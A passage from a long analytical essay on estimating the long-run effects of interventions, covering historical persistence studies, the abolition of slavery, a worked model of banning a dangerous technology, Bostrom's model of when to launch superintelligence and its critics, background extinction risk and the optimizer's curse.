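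Neighbouring Laos seems to be an exception. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) finds that the legacy of the secret American bombing campaign has held back growth in the country, which is still one of the poorest in the world. Unexploded bombs are an obvious possible cause, since they continue to do harm long after a war by making fields unsafe to plough. But Vietnam has many unexploded bombs too, so they cannot fully explain why the two countries differ.

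These results don't rule out lasting harm from the bombing. A city regains its size when newcomers replace the dead, but its size doesn't measure who was lost or never born. If each person killed lost 30 healthy years, as Tarsney assumes, the raids on Japan destroyed 9 million healthy years, which later growth did not restore. The people killed also had no further children.

Comparisons within a country also miss an upheaval's effects on the whole country. Davis and Weinstein measured each city's share of the Japanese population, which would not have changed if the war had made every city poorer to the same degree. In Vietnam, the government might have moved investment from untouched districts to ruined ones. The ruined districts would then have caught up partly because the untouched ones grew less, and the comparison would show no difference even though both were poorer than they would have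 been without the war.

### Why nearby places are weak evidence

The economist Morgan Kelly has argued since 2019 that many studies of persistence overstate the strength of their evidence. These studies typically look for a link between an event in a place's distant past and how that place is doing today. But neighbouring places resemble each other in soil, climate, religion and trade, and they have often gone through the same upheavals, so a researcher with data on 400 counties has far fewer than 400 independent cases. The usual formulas assume the cases are independent and therefore give a standard error, the estimate's typical margin of uncertainty, that is too small.

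To see how much it can matter, suppose that the 400 counties belong to 20 regions of 20 counties each, and that an upheaval hit either the whole of a region or none of it. Suppose also that the other influences on two counties in the same region have a correlation of 0.5. The true variance of the estimate is then larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.5 = 10.5,

and the standard error should be about 3.2 times as large. The 400 counties provide as much information as 38 independent ones. A result that looked to be four standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance about once in 16,000 tries, is really only 1.2 standard errors away, and chance would produce that more than one time in five.

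Kelly also replaced the historical variable in published studies with random values that change gradually across the map, as real geography does. These values often explained present-day outcomes about as well as the history had. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Kelly applied simple checks for regional trends to 25 studies from leading journals. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. Kelly has changed both the tests and the set of studies between versions of this work, so I would rely on the finding that most results lost significance, but not on an exact percentage.

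A result that fails such a test might still be true, because failing only means that researchers cannot use the data to tell the effect of history from a regional pattern with some other cause. The corrections can also remove real effects. If an empire ruled the whole western half of a country, adjusting for differences between west and east removes most of the empire's effect too. Kelly's criticism is weaker where researchers compare villages a few kilometres apart on either side of an old border, or can trace in archives how an effect passed from one generation to the next.

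The German study is fairly exposed to this problem. The French occupied a connected block of territory, but in calculating their standard errors, Acemoglu and colleagues allowed only for similarity over time within a territory and treated neighbouring territories as independent. The main comparison also included only 13 territories. When they corrected for that small number, the probability of getting their main estimate for 1900 by chance rose from 15% to 29%. The Japanese study is less exposed because bombers burned Osaka but spared Kyoto, less than 50 kilometres away.

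### Was the abolition of slavery bound to come?

In the 1770s, slavery was legal in most of the world, as it had been for thousands of years. Britain banned its subjects from the slave trade in 1807 and passed a law in 1833 that freed about 800,000 people in its colonies. By 1888, slavery was illegal throughout the Americas. Abolition is the example people most often give of a deliberate moral improvement that lasted, but historians disagree about whether it would have happened without the campaigners. They argue from motives, timing and economic records.

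Those who think abolition was contingent point out that slavery was still profitable. Seymour Drescher argued in *Econocide* (1977) that trade figures show Britain's slave colonies still growing in value when Parliament banned the slave trade. He was answering Eric Williams, who had argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery when its Caribbean colonies were in decline and its industrialists no longer needed them. In the United States, the price of enslaved people was near its peak just before the Civil War, so buyers evidently did not expect slavery to end soon. If economic change was not about to end slavery, then ending it depended on politics and moral conviction.

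The politics of abolition could have gone differently. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown traces the British abolition campaign to a small number of Quakers and evangelicals, whose cause became useful to others after the American Revolution shook Britain's confidence in its own virtue. Without that crisis, the campaign might have started much later or found fewer allies. Abolition could also be reversed. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. In the twentieth century, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union forced millions of people to work in camps and factories, which shows that an industrial economy is compatible with mass forced labour. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill uses such evidence to argue that slavery might have lasted into the modern world.

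On the other side, slavery came under attack from several directions within a few decades. Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777, Pennsylvania began gradual emancipation in 1780, and the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose in 1791 and freed themselves by force. Enslaved people resisted wherever slavery existed, so keeping the issue alive did not depend on any one group of campaigners. As more people could read and vote, governments also found it harder to defend equality at home and slavery abroad. On this view, if the British campaign had failed in the 1780s, another would have succeeded a generation or two later.

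Abolitions influenced each other, so their number is weaker evidence than it looks. British and American Quakers exchanged letters and pamphlets, and Britain later used treaties, money and its navy to push other countries, including Brazil in 1850, into ending the slave trade. As with neighbouring counties, the cases are not independent, and twenty abolitions might count as only three or four. The Haitian revolution is the best candidate for a separate case, although it too drew on the upheaval in France.

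I think there is good evidence that abolition could have come decades later. The evidence that it might never have come is much weaker, because every later attempt would have had to fail as well. The campaigners did immense good even if they only brought abolition forward by a few decades. Almost 4 million people were enslaved in the United States in 1860, and another thirty years of slavery for that number would have meant about 120 million person-years in bondage. But anyone who wants to use abolition as proof that people can improve the very distant future has to defend the claim that slavery might otherwise never have ended.

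### How far the historical record reaches

Past cases can give an evaluator a rough starting point. Physical destruction by itself usually stops affecting where people live and work within a few decades. New laws can disappear as soon as the old rulers return, as in Brunswick, or survive because someone benefits from them, as in the Rhineland. Political attitudes can outlive the regime that formed them by at least a generation, as in eastern Germany. If someone claims that a planned war or reform will matter for two hundred years, these cases are a reason to ask which group will want to preserve the resulting change, and whether other places would make the same change in the meantime.

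The starting point is rough because nobody chose the cases at random. Researchers look for upheavals that left good records, and journals may prefer a surprising result, such as a medieval event that still affects elections, to a finding that an event had no lasting effect. Effects that vanished early are therefore probably under-represented.

The existing historical record is too short to show that effects last for thousands of years, however carefully it is studied. Suppose researchers found ten independent upheavals whose effects had all lasted 200 years. That would give them 2,000 years of observation with no effect ending, a far better record than anyone has. Yet if effects ended at a constant rate of 0.15% a year, and so lasted only about 670 years on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing such a record. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below the 0.0135%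 a year that Tarsney's model requires when people settle the stars, researchers would need about 22,000 years of observation, or 111 independent upheavals each followed for two centuries with no effect ending. The rate may still be that low, but the argument for it has to come from a mechanism, such as the ones MacAskill describes, and not from the historical record.

We also cannot judge from these comparisons whether an upheaval was worthwhile as a whole. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that faster growth would not show that the French reforms had improved people's welfare, because the French imposed them by force and the occupation caused great suffering. Town life was not always an improvement either, since people in nineteenth-century cities often died younger than villagers. The wars between 1792 and 1815 also killed millions of Europeans, both in territories that the French ruled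 and in territories that they did not, so most of those deaths drop out of the result when researchers subtract one group from the other.

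## Building an estimate: should a dangerous technology be delayed?

To estimate whether the fifty-year ban would leave the future better, we need numbers for the value lost through delay, the risk the ban averts and the damage that enforcing it might do. We invented the numbers in the first two parts below. For these, we assume an impersonal view without discounting, and a baseline in which no government restricts the technology.

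### What fifty years of delay cost

Suppose humanity has a million years ahead of it, and that both the average year and the final year are worth ten times as much as a year today. If a year today is worth 1 unit, the whole future is worth 10 million. Now suppose the ban holds back every kind of progress by fifty years, while humanity's end comes on a fixed date. By Ord's formula for an advancement, with the sign reversed, people lose

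(10 − 1) × 50 = 450 units,

or 0.0045% of the total. If the end also comes fifty years later, the delay is instead a gain of 50 units, or 0.0005%.

Economists seldom ask which case applies, because their models usually assume that progress continues forever. Ord finds this troublingly similar to a Ponzi scheme, since each advancement borrows from the following year and an endless future has no final year in which the debt must be repaid.

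In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that if people could one day settle the surrounding galaxies, each second of delay would forgo about 10¹⁴ human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of ten million years would use up less than 1% of the time available. Raising the chance of ever settling them by one percentage point would more than make up for that loss. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) describes the earlier essay as showing that, on an impersonal view, even very long delays can in theory be best, provided they lower existential risk.

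The fifty-year ban gives a similar result. If it raised humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 92%, the expected value of the future would rise by 2.2%, nearly 500 times the value lost to the delay. The delay would cancel that gain only if the future lasted about 2,100 years or less.

A ban on one technology wouldn't delay all progress. Ord distinguishes advancing all progress from differential progress, which advances some kinds relative to others. Differential progress can change how long humanity lasts and what sort of future it has. Ord adds that if advancing everything were bad but advancing some parts were good, advancing the remaining parts would be even worse. That might justify delaying some technologies while moral and institutional progress continues. The ban would have this kind of selective effect, so its value depends mainly on how it affects humanity's survival and the society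 that survives. The model below leaves out any losses from the delay itself.

### A model of the ban

Let a normal future be worth 1 and extinction 0. Without the ban, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, so the future has an expected value of 0.90.

With the ban, survival depends on whether states obey it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they do, in which case the risk of extinction falls to 5%. There is a 40% chance that some state carries on in secret, with fewer safeguards and no outside criticism, and the risk rises to 12.5%. The overall risk is

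0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 8%,

which gives a 92% chance of survival.

The ban also needs inspectors with the power to enter any laboratory in the world. Suppose that, if humanity survives, there is a probability q that this power hardens into a lasting regime that nobody can remove, and that the future under that regime is worth a fraction s of a normal one. The value of the ban is then

0.92 × (1 − q(1 − s)).

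If s is 0.5, the ban is worth 0.906 when q is 3%, which is better than doing nothing, and 0.892 when q is 6%, which is worse. The two options are equally good when q is (1 − 0.90/0.92)/(1 − s), or about 4.3%. There have been a few international inspectorates but no world government, so nobody has the data to tell a 3% chance of such a regime from a 6% chance.

The break-even point depends on how much safer the ban makes people and on how bad the regime would be.

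| Chance of survival with the ban | Regime worthless (s = 0) | Half as good (s = 0.5) | Nearly as good (s = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 11% |
| 92% | 2.2% | 4.3% | 22% |
| 95% | 5.3% | 10.5% | 53% |

People who disagree about s may be disagreeing about ethics. Someone who thinks comfortable, long-lived people lose little by living under a permanent government could accept a 20% chance of one, while even 3% would be too high for someone who thinks such a life is barely worth having. Disagreements about the chance of survival are mostly empirical. If states had only a 40% chance of obeying the ban, the chance of survival would rise to just 90.5%, and with s at 0.5 the break-even value of q would fall to 1.1%. If the chance of compliance were below one in three, the ban would make extinction more likely and would be a mistake even without any risk of tyranny.

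The two probabilities are also connected, so it isn't safe to improve one number in the model and assume that the others stay the same. If a tougher inspectorate raised the chance of compliance from 60% to 80%, the chance of survival would rise to 93.5%. But if it also raised the chance of a lasting regime from 3% to 8%, the ban would be worth 0.898, slightly less than no ban.

The model is also too favourable to inaction, because it counts the risk of a lasting tyrannical regime only against the ban. Such a regime could also arise without a ban, since the first state to master the technology might use it to dominate everyone else. If the chance of this is 5%, and the regime would again be half as good as a normal future, the value of doing nothing falls from 0.90 to 0.878. The break-even value of q then rises from 4.3% to 9.2%, so the ban is better even if q is 6%.

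Licensing, the alternative considered earlier, might still be better than the ban. If it gave a 91.5% chance of survival with only a 0.5% chance of a lasting regime, it would be worth 0.913, more than the ban is worth when q is 3%.

### Models in which speed is safer

Some economists have built models in which faster growth makes catastrophe less likely. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, is the best known. It argues that faster technological development usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even though it can raise the yearly risk in the short run.

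One of their reasons is that a fast-growing civilisation spends less time at each level of technology. Suppose humanity must pass through a dangerous stage with a 1% risk of destruction every year. If the stage lasts fifty years, the chance of surviving it is about 61%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts twenty-five years and the chance is 78%. A ban that extended the fifty-year stage to a hundred years would lower the chance to 37%.

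The calculation changes if the danger comes from each new invention instead of each passing year. With fifty inventions that each carry a 1% risk, the chance of survival is 61% however quickly they arrive. If haste raises the risk of each invention to 1.5%, that chance falls to 47%. Bostrom calls the two kinds of danger state risk, which builds up while people remain in a dangerous situation, and transition risk, which comes from moving to a new one. Ord considers Aschenbrenner and Trammell's model promising because it covers both kinds and the cases between them.

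Their other reason is that people will give up more consumption to reduce risk as they get richer, because an extra pound of consumption matters less to them while staying alive matters at least as much. The yearly risk therefore rises at first and later falls, and growth brings the safer period closer. In an earlier version of the paper, as Bostrom summarises it, Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity is in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection.

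This is a good argument against slowing the whole economy, but a weaker one against banning a single dangerous technology, because a ban could be the kind of protection that a richer society would choose. The argument also depends on governments turning wealth into safety reasonably well, and Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that sufficiently bad policy could cancel the benefit. Their disagreement with supporters of the ban is therefore mainly an empirical one about whether, and how much, the technology would protect people from dangers they already face. Ord cites fossil evidence that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 1,000 per century, so most of the benefit would have to come from reducing dangers that people have created.

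A related argument is that societies need steady growth to remain stable. Ord finds this plausible, but points out that it would support only some rates of growth. If 3–5% a year is the stable range, raising growth from 2% would help, but raising it from 5% might do harm.

In a 2024 paper, the economist Charles Jones models a planner who chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In Bostrom's summary, the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If people already have most of what they want, more wealth is a poor reason to risk their lives. But the tolerable risk becomes much greater if the AI also lowers death rates, because people can then gain years of life as well as wealth.

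### Counting only people now alive

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes this last point much further. Bostrom asks when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, if only the interests of people who already exist count. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

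His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left to live, because global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. After a successful launch, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year, and live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

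(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 97%. The limit depends heavily on the success of the anti-ageing medicine. If people gained only 20 years, for a total of 60, it would be 33%.

Safety research might lower the risk before the launch, so Bostrom next asks how long people should wait. They die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by a constant percentage each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate r. The waiting time that maximises life expectancy is

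t\* = (1/r) × ln(p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

During each year of waiting, each person has about a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as safety research reduces the launch risk by enough to make up for those deaths, which it no longer does once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people starting from a 50% risk would wait 9.4 years and then launch with about a 19% chance of killing everyone. If research removed half the remaining risk each year, they would wait 3.9 years and launch with about a 3% chance.

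Bostrom then changes his assumptions about how people value the years they might gain. He first discounts later years at 3% a year. Next, he assumes life after the launch is twice as good as life now. Finally, he counts ten extra years as worth less to someone who would otherwise live 1,390 years than to someone who would otherwise live 30. The table gives the best wait for four combinations of starting risk and yearly safety progress. Each version keeps the changes from those above it.

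| Version | 20% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 1% progress | 80% risk, 1% progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | no wait | 14.3 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | no wait | 6.7 years | no wait | 27.1 years |
| Extra years worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

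In the third column, the best wait goes from zero to 29 years, back to zero, and then to about 4 years. Only the value that people place on their own future years changes between these results, not the facts about AI. Bostrom emphasises that most waits are modest, which is true when safety research makes rapid progress. But when progress is slow and the starting risk is high, the results are far less stable than his general conclusion suggests.

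His more elaborate models let the rate of safety progress vary. Before anyone has a system capable of becoming superintelligence, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once such a system exists, they can study it directly, and Bostrom expects a burst of rapid progress lasting weeks or months. Progress would remain fast for perhaps another year, then slow down and eventually almost stop. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for some months or a few years after the system exists but before its full release. In some of them, hurrying to reach that stage is also worthwhile, because a year of safety research achieves more then than before.

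He also includes safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 90% risk will fail repeatedly, but one with a 20% risk will usually pass, so the tests are better at exposing very dangerous systems than at confirming safe ones. With these tests, people do better to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing than to fix a date in advance. The same reasoning counts against committing in advance to a fifty-year technology ban, unless reviewing the ban along the way would make it much easier to abandon.

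If a treatment for ageing arrived without superintelligence, people could wait much longer for superintelligence. Bostrom imagines that age-related decline is about to slow by 90%. Fifty years of safety research would then expose people to less risk of death than ten years of waiting does now. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore usually shortens the ideal delay.

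### The same formula on an impersonal view

In a note at the start of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse the impersonal view as well, but left it out because the paper was already long. He adds that he might never return to it. A small change to his formula gives a rough version of the missing analysis.

On an impersonal view, deaths during the wait are still bad, but new people are born and the future continues. The main drawback of waiting is therefore the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose this chance is 0.1% a year and a successful launch would remove it, so we replace m₀ with 0.001 and m₁ with zero. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait increases from 9.4 years to 38, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to just under 1%. If the chance of destruction from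 other causes is only 0.01% a year, the best wait is nearly 60 years, and the risk at launch is about 0.1%.

Two people could therefore agree about everything to do with AI and still disagree by decades about when to launch it, only because one of them counts future generations. They would agree again if safety research stopped making progress. Suppose it removed 10% of the remaining risk each year for ten years and then stopped. The risk would stay at 17%, and someone who intended to launch eventually would have no reason to wait longer on either view. The case for a very long delay depends on both an impersonal view and decades of useful safety research.

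### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom's formulas assume that one person can set the launch date. He acknowledges that nobody can, and lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Work might move underground or to less cooperative states. An exemption for national security might shift it from companies to armies. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Computer hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, making later progress sudden and more dangerous than steady progress would have been. A pause that governments had presented as temporary might become permanent.

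The model of the ban already includes some of these dangers. The 40% branch in which survival becomes less likely represents secret work, and the lasting regime represents an enforcement system that turns totalitarian. The model would need another term for the possibility that the ban becomes permanent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that governments never lift the ban, and that a future without the technology would be worth 80% of a normal one. Leaving out any risk of tyranny, the value of the ban then falls from 0.92 to 0.911, which removes nearly half of its advantage over doing nothing.

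Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures is, so his list cannot show that pauses do more harm than good on average. He also notes that even an unsuccessful campaign might increase funding for safety research. The list is most useful for comparing different kinds of pause. A leading developer could use its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. This kind of pause needs no inspectors and ends on its own when a competitor catches up, but Bostrom notes that any lead is currently only a few months. A moratorium by one government could last longer, but with more risk of bureaucracy and military secrecy. A strictly enforced international prohibition would leave less room for secret military work, but it would be the most likely to become permanent because development could not continue in any country.

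Real proposals differ in the same way. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an indefinite worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom describes a more limited option in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

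### What Bostrom's critics object to

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom criticizes the moral assumptions in Bostrom's paper. Bostrom counts only people alive today, and mostly counts their wellbeing rather than what they want. Haggstrom is alive today and cares about future generations, but the calculation leaves out that preference. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He says it is a kind of paternalism to insist that they would accept a far higher risk if they understood their own interests.

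Bostrom said that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and that he was leaving the impersonal view for later. Haggstrom thinks this is not enough, because researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if policymakers may act on it before the rest appears.

Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a total prohibition, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. This objection is about who is entitled to take the risk, so a more accurate estimate of life expectancy could not answer it. Supporters of a ban face a similar question, since people who are dying now might have lived if the technology had come sooner. One can reply that letting people die of old age is different from exposing them to a new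 danger, but this relies on a moral distinction between doing harm and allowing it, which Bostrom's model doesn't contain.

A critic on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper illustrated the distinction with an example. In the simple model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everybody would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have descendants.

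Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. He said the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that the later models include some of what it omits. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. The first reply is a fair defence of the simple model, but some of the later models still favour launching at risks that most people would find appalling. The second is less convincing, because launching a superintelligence would be a deliberate act by particular people who knew the risk.

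Other forum critics said that existing people want their children to live well and do not want the world to end. Bostrom agreed, and said he did not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete ethics. He regards it as one part of a more plausible view, and thinks philosophers can learn something by working out each part separately. He also argued that concern for children favours waiting while concern for ageing parents favours haste, so the two may roughly cancel out. But this argument leaves out the wish for humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died.

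Even a modest concern for later generations makes a large difference. One critic suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a maximum life expectancy of about 910 years. If people accept about 819 instead, they can wait nearly 20 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. This compromise seems a better guide to what most people want than either extreme, although nobody has measured how much they would give up.

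Some of the objections concern the baseline, Bostrom's claim that everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence. Critics answered that medical research might defeat ageing without it, and that he models such a breakthrough without estimating how likely it is. If there were a 20% chance that existing people would reach the 1,400 years anyway, their life expectancy without superintelligence would be 312 years instead of 40, and the limit in the simple model would fall from 97% to 78%. The verdict would still be the same at a risk of 20% or even 50%. In the models where people choose when to launch, the prospect of a treatment matters more because it gives them a reason to wait. Bostrom agreed that progress on ageing would justify a longer wait, but said that it has so far been slow.

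Another criticism is that the worst outcome in the model is death. Superintelligence might instead leave people in permanent servitude to the AI or to whoever controls it. If a failed launch meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, the limit would fall from 97% to 49%. Bostrom's simple model in effect gives such a failure a probability of zero, but its likelihood is an empirical question.

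The impersonal argument for delay has critics too. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a forum post, compares it to a proposal that a country enter a catastrophic war because somebody has calculated that the benefits will be enormous over the next billion years. Almost nobody would accept such a proposal. The post also expresses doubt, as Schwitzgebel does, that anyone can predict effects over such a period, and notes that experts still disagree even about housing policy.

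This objection applies more strongly to some parts of the ban model than to others. The rise in survival from 90% to 92% depends on dangers in the coming decades. Those are hard to forecast, but we don't have to know what life will be like in a million years to know that extinction would prevent it. Estimating the loss from the lasting regime does require a very distant forecast, since a regime can halve the value of the whole future only if it survives for nearly all of it. Suppose the future contains a million years of equal value, and the regime halves the value of each year it lasts but falls after a thousand years. It would then reduce the total value by 0.05% instead of 50%. The ban would be better than doing nothing even if the regime were certain to arise, although some forty generations would have to live under it.

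## Checking how far an estimate can be trusted

In one version of the ban model, the ban scored 0.906 and doing nothing scored 0.90. A difference that small could come from one generous assumption, or from people's habit of modelling proposals they already like. Other governments may have made the same calculation and reached a different answer, and perhaps nobody can make the kind of forecasts the model uses as inputs. Evaluators can check for each of these errors separately.

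### Varying the assumptions that carry the result

An evaluator can change each number in turn to the lowest and highest values a reasonable person would defend, and see which changes reverse the verdict. This exposes estimates that depend on one convenient guess, but only if she also varies the unstated assumptions. In estimates of existential risk, one of the most important of these is the level of background risk, the risk in later centuries that the intervention does not reduce.

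In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad starts from a simple model of Ord's in which every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction, r. The future is then worth (1 − r)/r centuries, which is 4 if r is 20%. Suppose an intervention cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18% and changes nothing later. Humanity now has an 82% chance of surviving the century, and if it survives, it gets this century plus an expected 4 more. The future is then worth 0.82 × 5 = 4.1 centuries, so the intervention has added 0.1 centuries, or ten years.

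If the risk instead drops to 0.01% per century after this one, survivors can expect 10,000 centuries, and the same cut of two percentage points adds 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 centuries. An intervention that loses the equivalent of fifty years of present value therefore does much more harm than good on the first assumption, but far more good than harm on the second. The table applies Thorstad's formula to dangerous periods of different lengths, with a 20% risk in each dangerous century and the same cut to 18% in this one.

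| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 |

In the simple model, halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, and both are worth the value of half a century. People who think humanity is in great danger usually take this as a reason to value risk reduction more, but in this model it isn't one. Thorstad concludes that people who think the present is very dangerous can call risk reduction astronomically valuable only if they are optimistic about what follows.

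Other changes to the model help less than one might expect. If the intervention cut the risk by a tenth in every century, not just this one, it would add 0.56 centuries. If instead the value of each century grew steadily, so that the tenth century was worth ten times the first, the gain would be 0.5 times the value of the present century. Growth with the cube of time, as when people spread through space, raises the gain to 60.5 times, but only if the spread begins at once. *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, a forum digest of another paper by Thorstad, reports that if settlers in Tarsney's cubic-growth model need 1,000 years to colonise each planet, the highest extinction risk at which work on survival is still the better choice falls from 1.35% per century to about 0.145%.

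*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) also criticises quoting cumulative risk instead of risk per period, because a modest-sounding cumulative figure can hide a very strong assumption. For example, if the risk were constant, Greaves and MacAskill's 1% chance that civilisation lasts a billion years would require it to be about 1 in 2 million per century.

Researchers disagree about whether risk will fall so far. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this short on detail and tries to quantify one part of it, international unity. A country with 5% of the world's people that began to care about everyone would have twenty times as many people to protect, but risk would have to fall by a factor of 2,000 to go from 20% to 0.01%. Others expect settling other planets to make humanity safer. But Ord puts natural risks such as asteroids at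 only about 1 in 10,000 over the next century, out of a total of 1 in 6, and a plague or hostile AI that could kill everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars too. Thorstad also doubts Aschenbrenner's argument that richer societies will spend more on safety, because the version Thorstad examines assumes that consumption drives the danger, whereas most pessimists blame technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can deflect one towards it.

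On the other side, the high risk is evidently new. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) quotes Ord's argument that natural risk cannot be as high as 1% per century, because humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries. At that rate, its chance of surviving so long would have been about 1 in 540 million. A danger that arrived recently may also pass, particularly if most of it is what Bostrom calls transition risk. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the forum version of Thorstad's argument, adds that engineers routinely cut failure rates by factors larger than 2,000. They have done so with aircraft, but they learned how by studying crashes, and nobody could study human extinction afterwards. Thorstad sets aside, in a footnote, the possibility that advanced AI will end the dangerous period. This is a large omission, because MacAskill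 thinks AGI could make stable institutions possible, and those institutions might also keep risk low.

Supporters of risk reduction do not have to be confident that lasting safety will come, because even a small chance of it can account for most of the expected value, as in Tarsney's model. If there is a 1% chance that risk falls to 0.01% per century after this one and a 99% chance that it stays at 20%, the expected gain is about 2.1 centuries, compared with 0.1 if risk is certain to stay at 20%. An evaluator should report both figures. Saving people alive today is also a reason to reduce the risk, whatever the background risk.

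### Correcting for selection

Suppose a government estimates the value of ten proposals and adopts the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen proposal will usually turn out worse than estimated, because favourable errors probably helped it rank first. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer’s Curse* (2006) and showed that it can be substantial. In their simplest illustration, which the forum wiki entry *Optimizer’s curse* reproduces, three options all have a true value of zero and each estimate has a typical error of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 too high on average. This average overestimate rises to 1.54 with ten options and 2.51 with a hundred.

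The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in actual value, since the one with the highest estimate then tends to be the best. Smith and Winkler's first published figures for this were wrong because of a fault in their simulation. Their 2007 correction replaced the figures but did not change the pattern.

The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would expect of such an option before looking at the estimate. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The optimizer's curse and how to beat it*, describes the procedure, which is to apply Bayes' rule to every option and then choose by the adjusted values. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, the adjusted value is

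m + (x − m) × σ² / (σ² + s²),

where x is the estimate, s is its typical error, and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each estimate towards the prior mean. With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of +6 with an error of 3, the fraction is 1/(1 + 9), or a tenth. The estimate supports only +0.6, and there is still about a 26% chance that the true value is negative.

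| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Error of the estimate | Estimate | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +6 | +3.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | +6 | +0.6 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | +6 | +3.0 |
| −1 | 1 | 3 | +6 | −0.3 |

Shrinkage can change which option ranks highest. Suppose a ban has an estimate of +6 with an error of 3, while licensing has an estimate of +2 with an error of 1. Under the first prior in the table, the ban shrinks to +0.6 and licensing to +1.0. Drastic interventions will often rank lower after shrinkage because their effects are harder to estimate than those of modest ones. But an estimate of −6 with the same error of 3 would also shrink to −0.6, so the correction reduces forecasts of harm as much as forecasts of benefit and isn't a general argument for doing nothing.

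The last row of the table matters most for drastic interventions. Someone who believes that attempts to remake a society do harm on average should reject the ban even with an estimate of +6, and someone without that belief should accept it. Smith and Winkler call the Bayesian adjustment "disciplined skepticism", but it is disciplined only if people can defend the prior. When there are many similar options, analysts can estimate the prior from the options themselves, which is roughly what hierarchical Bayesian analysis does. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, this kind of analysis was used in both Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one published a year later. But there are few similar worldwide bans, so analysts can't easily estimate a prior for the ban this way.

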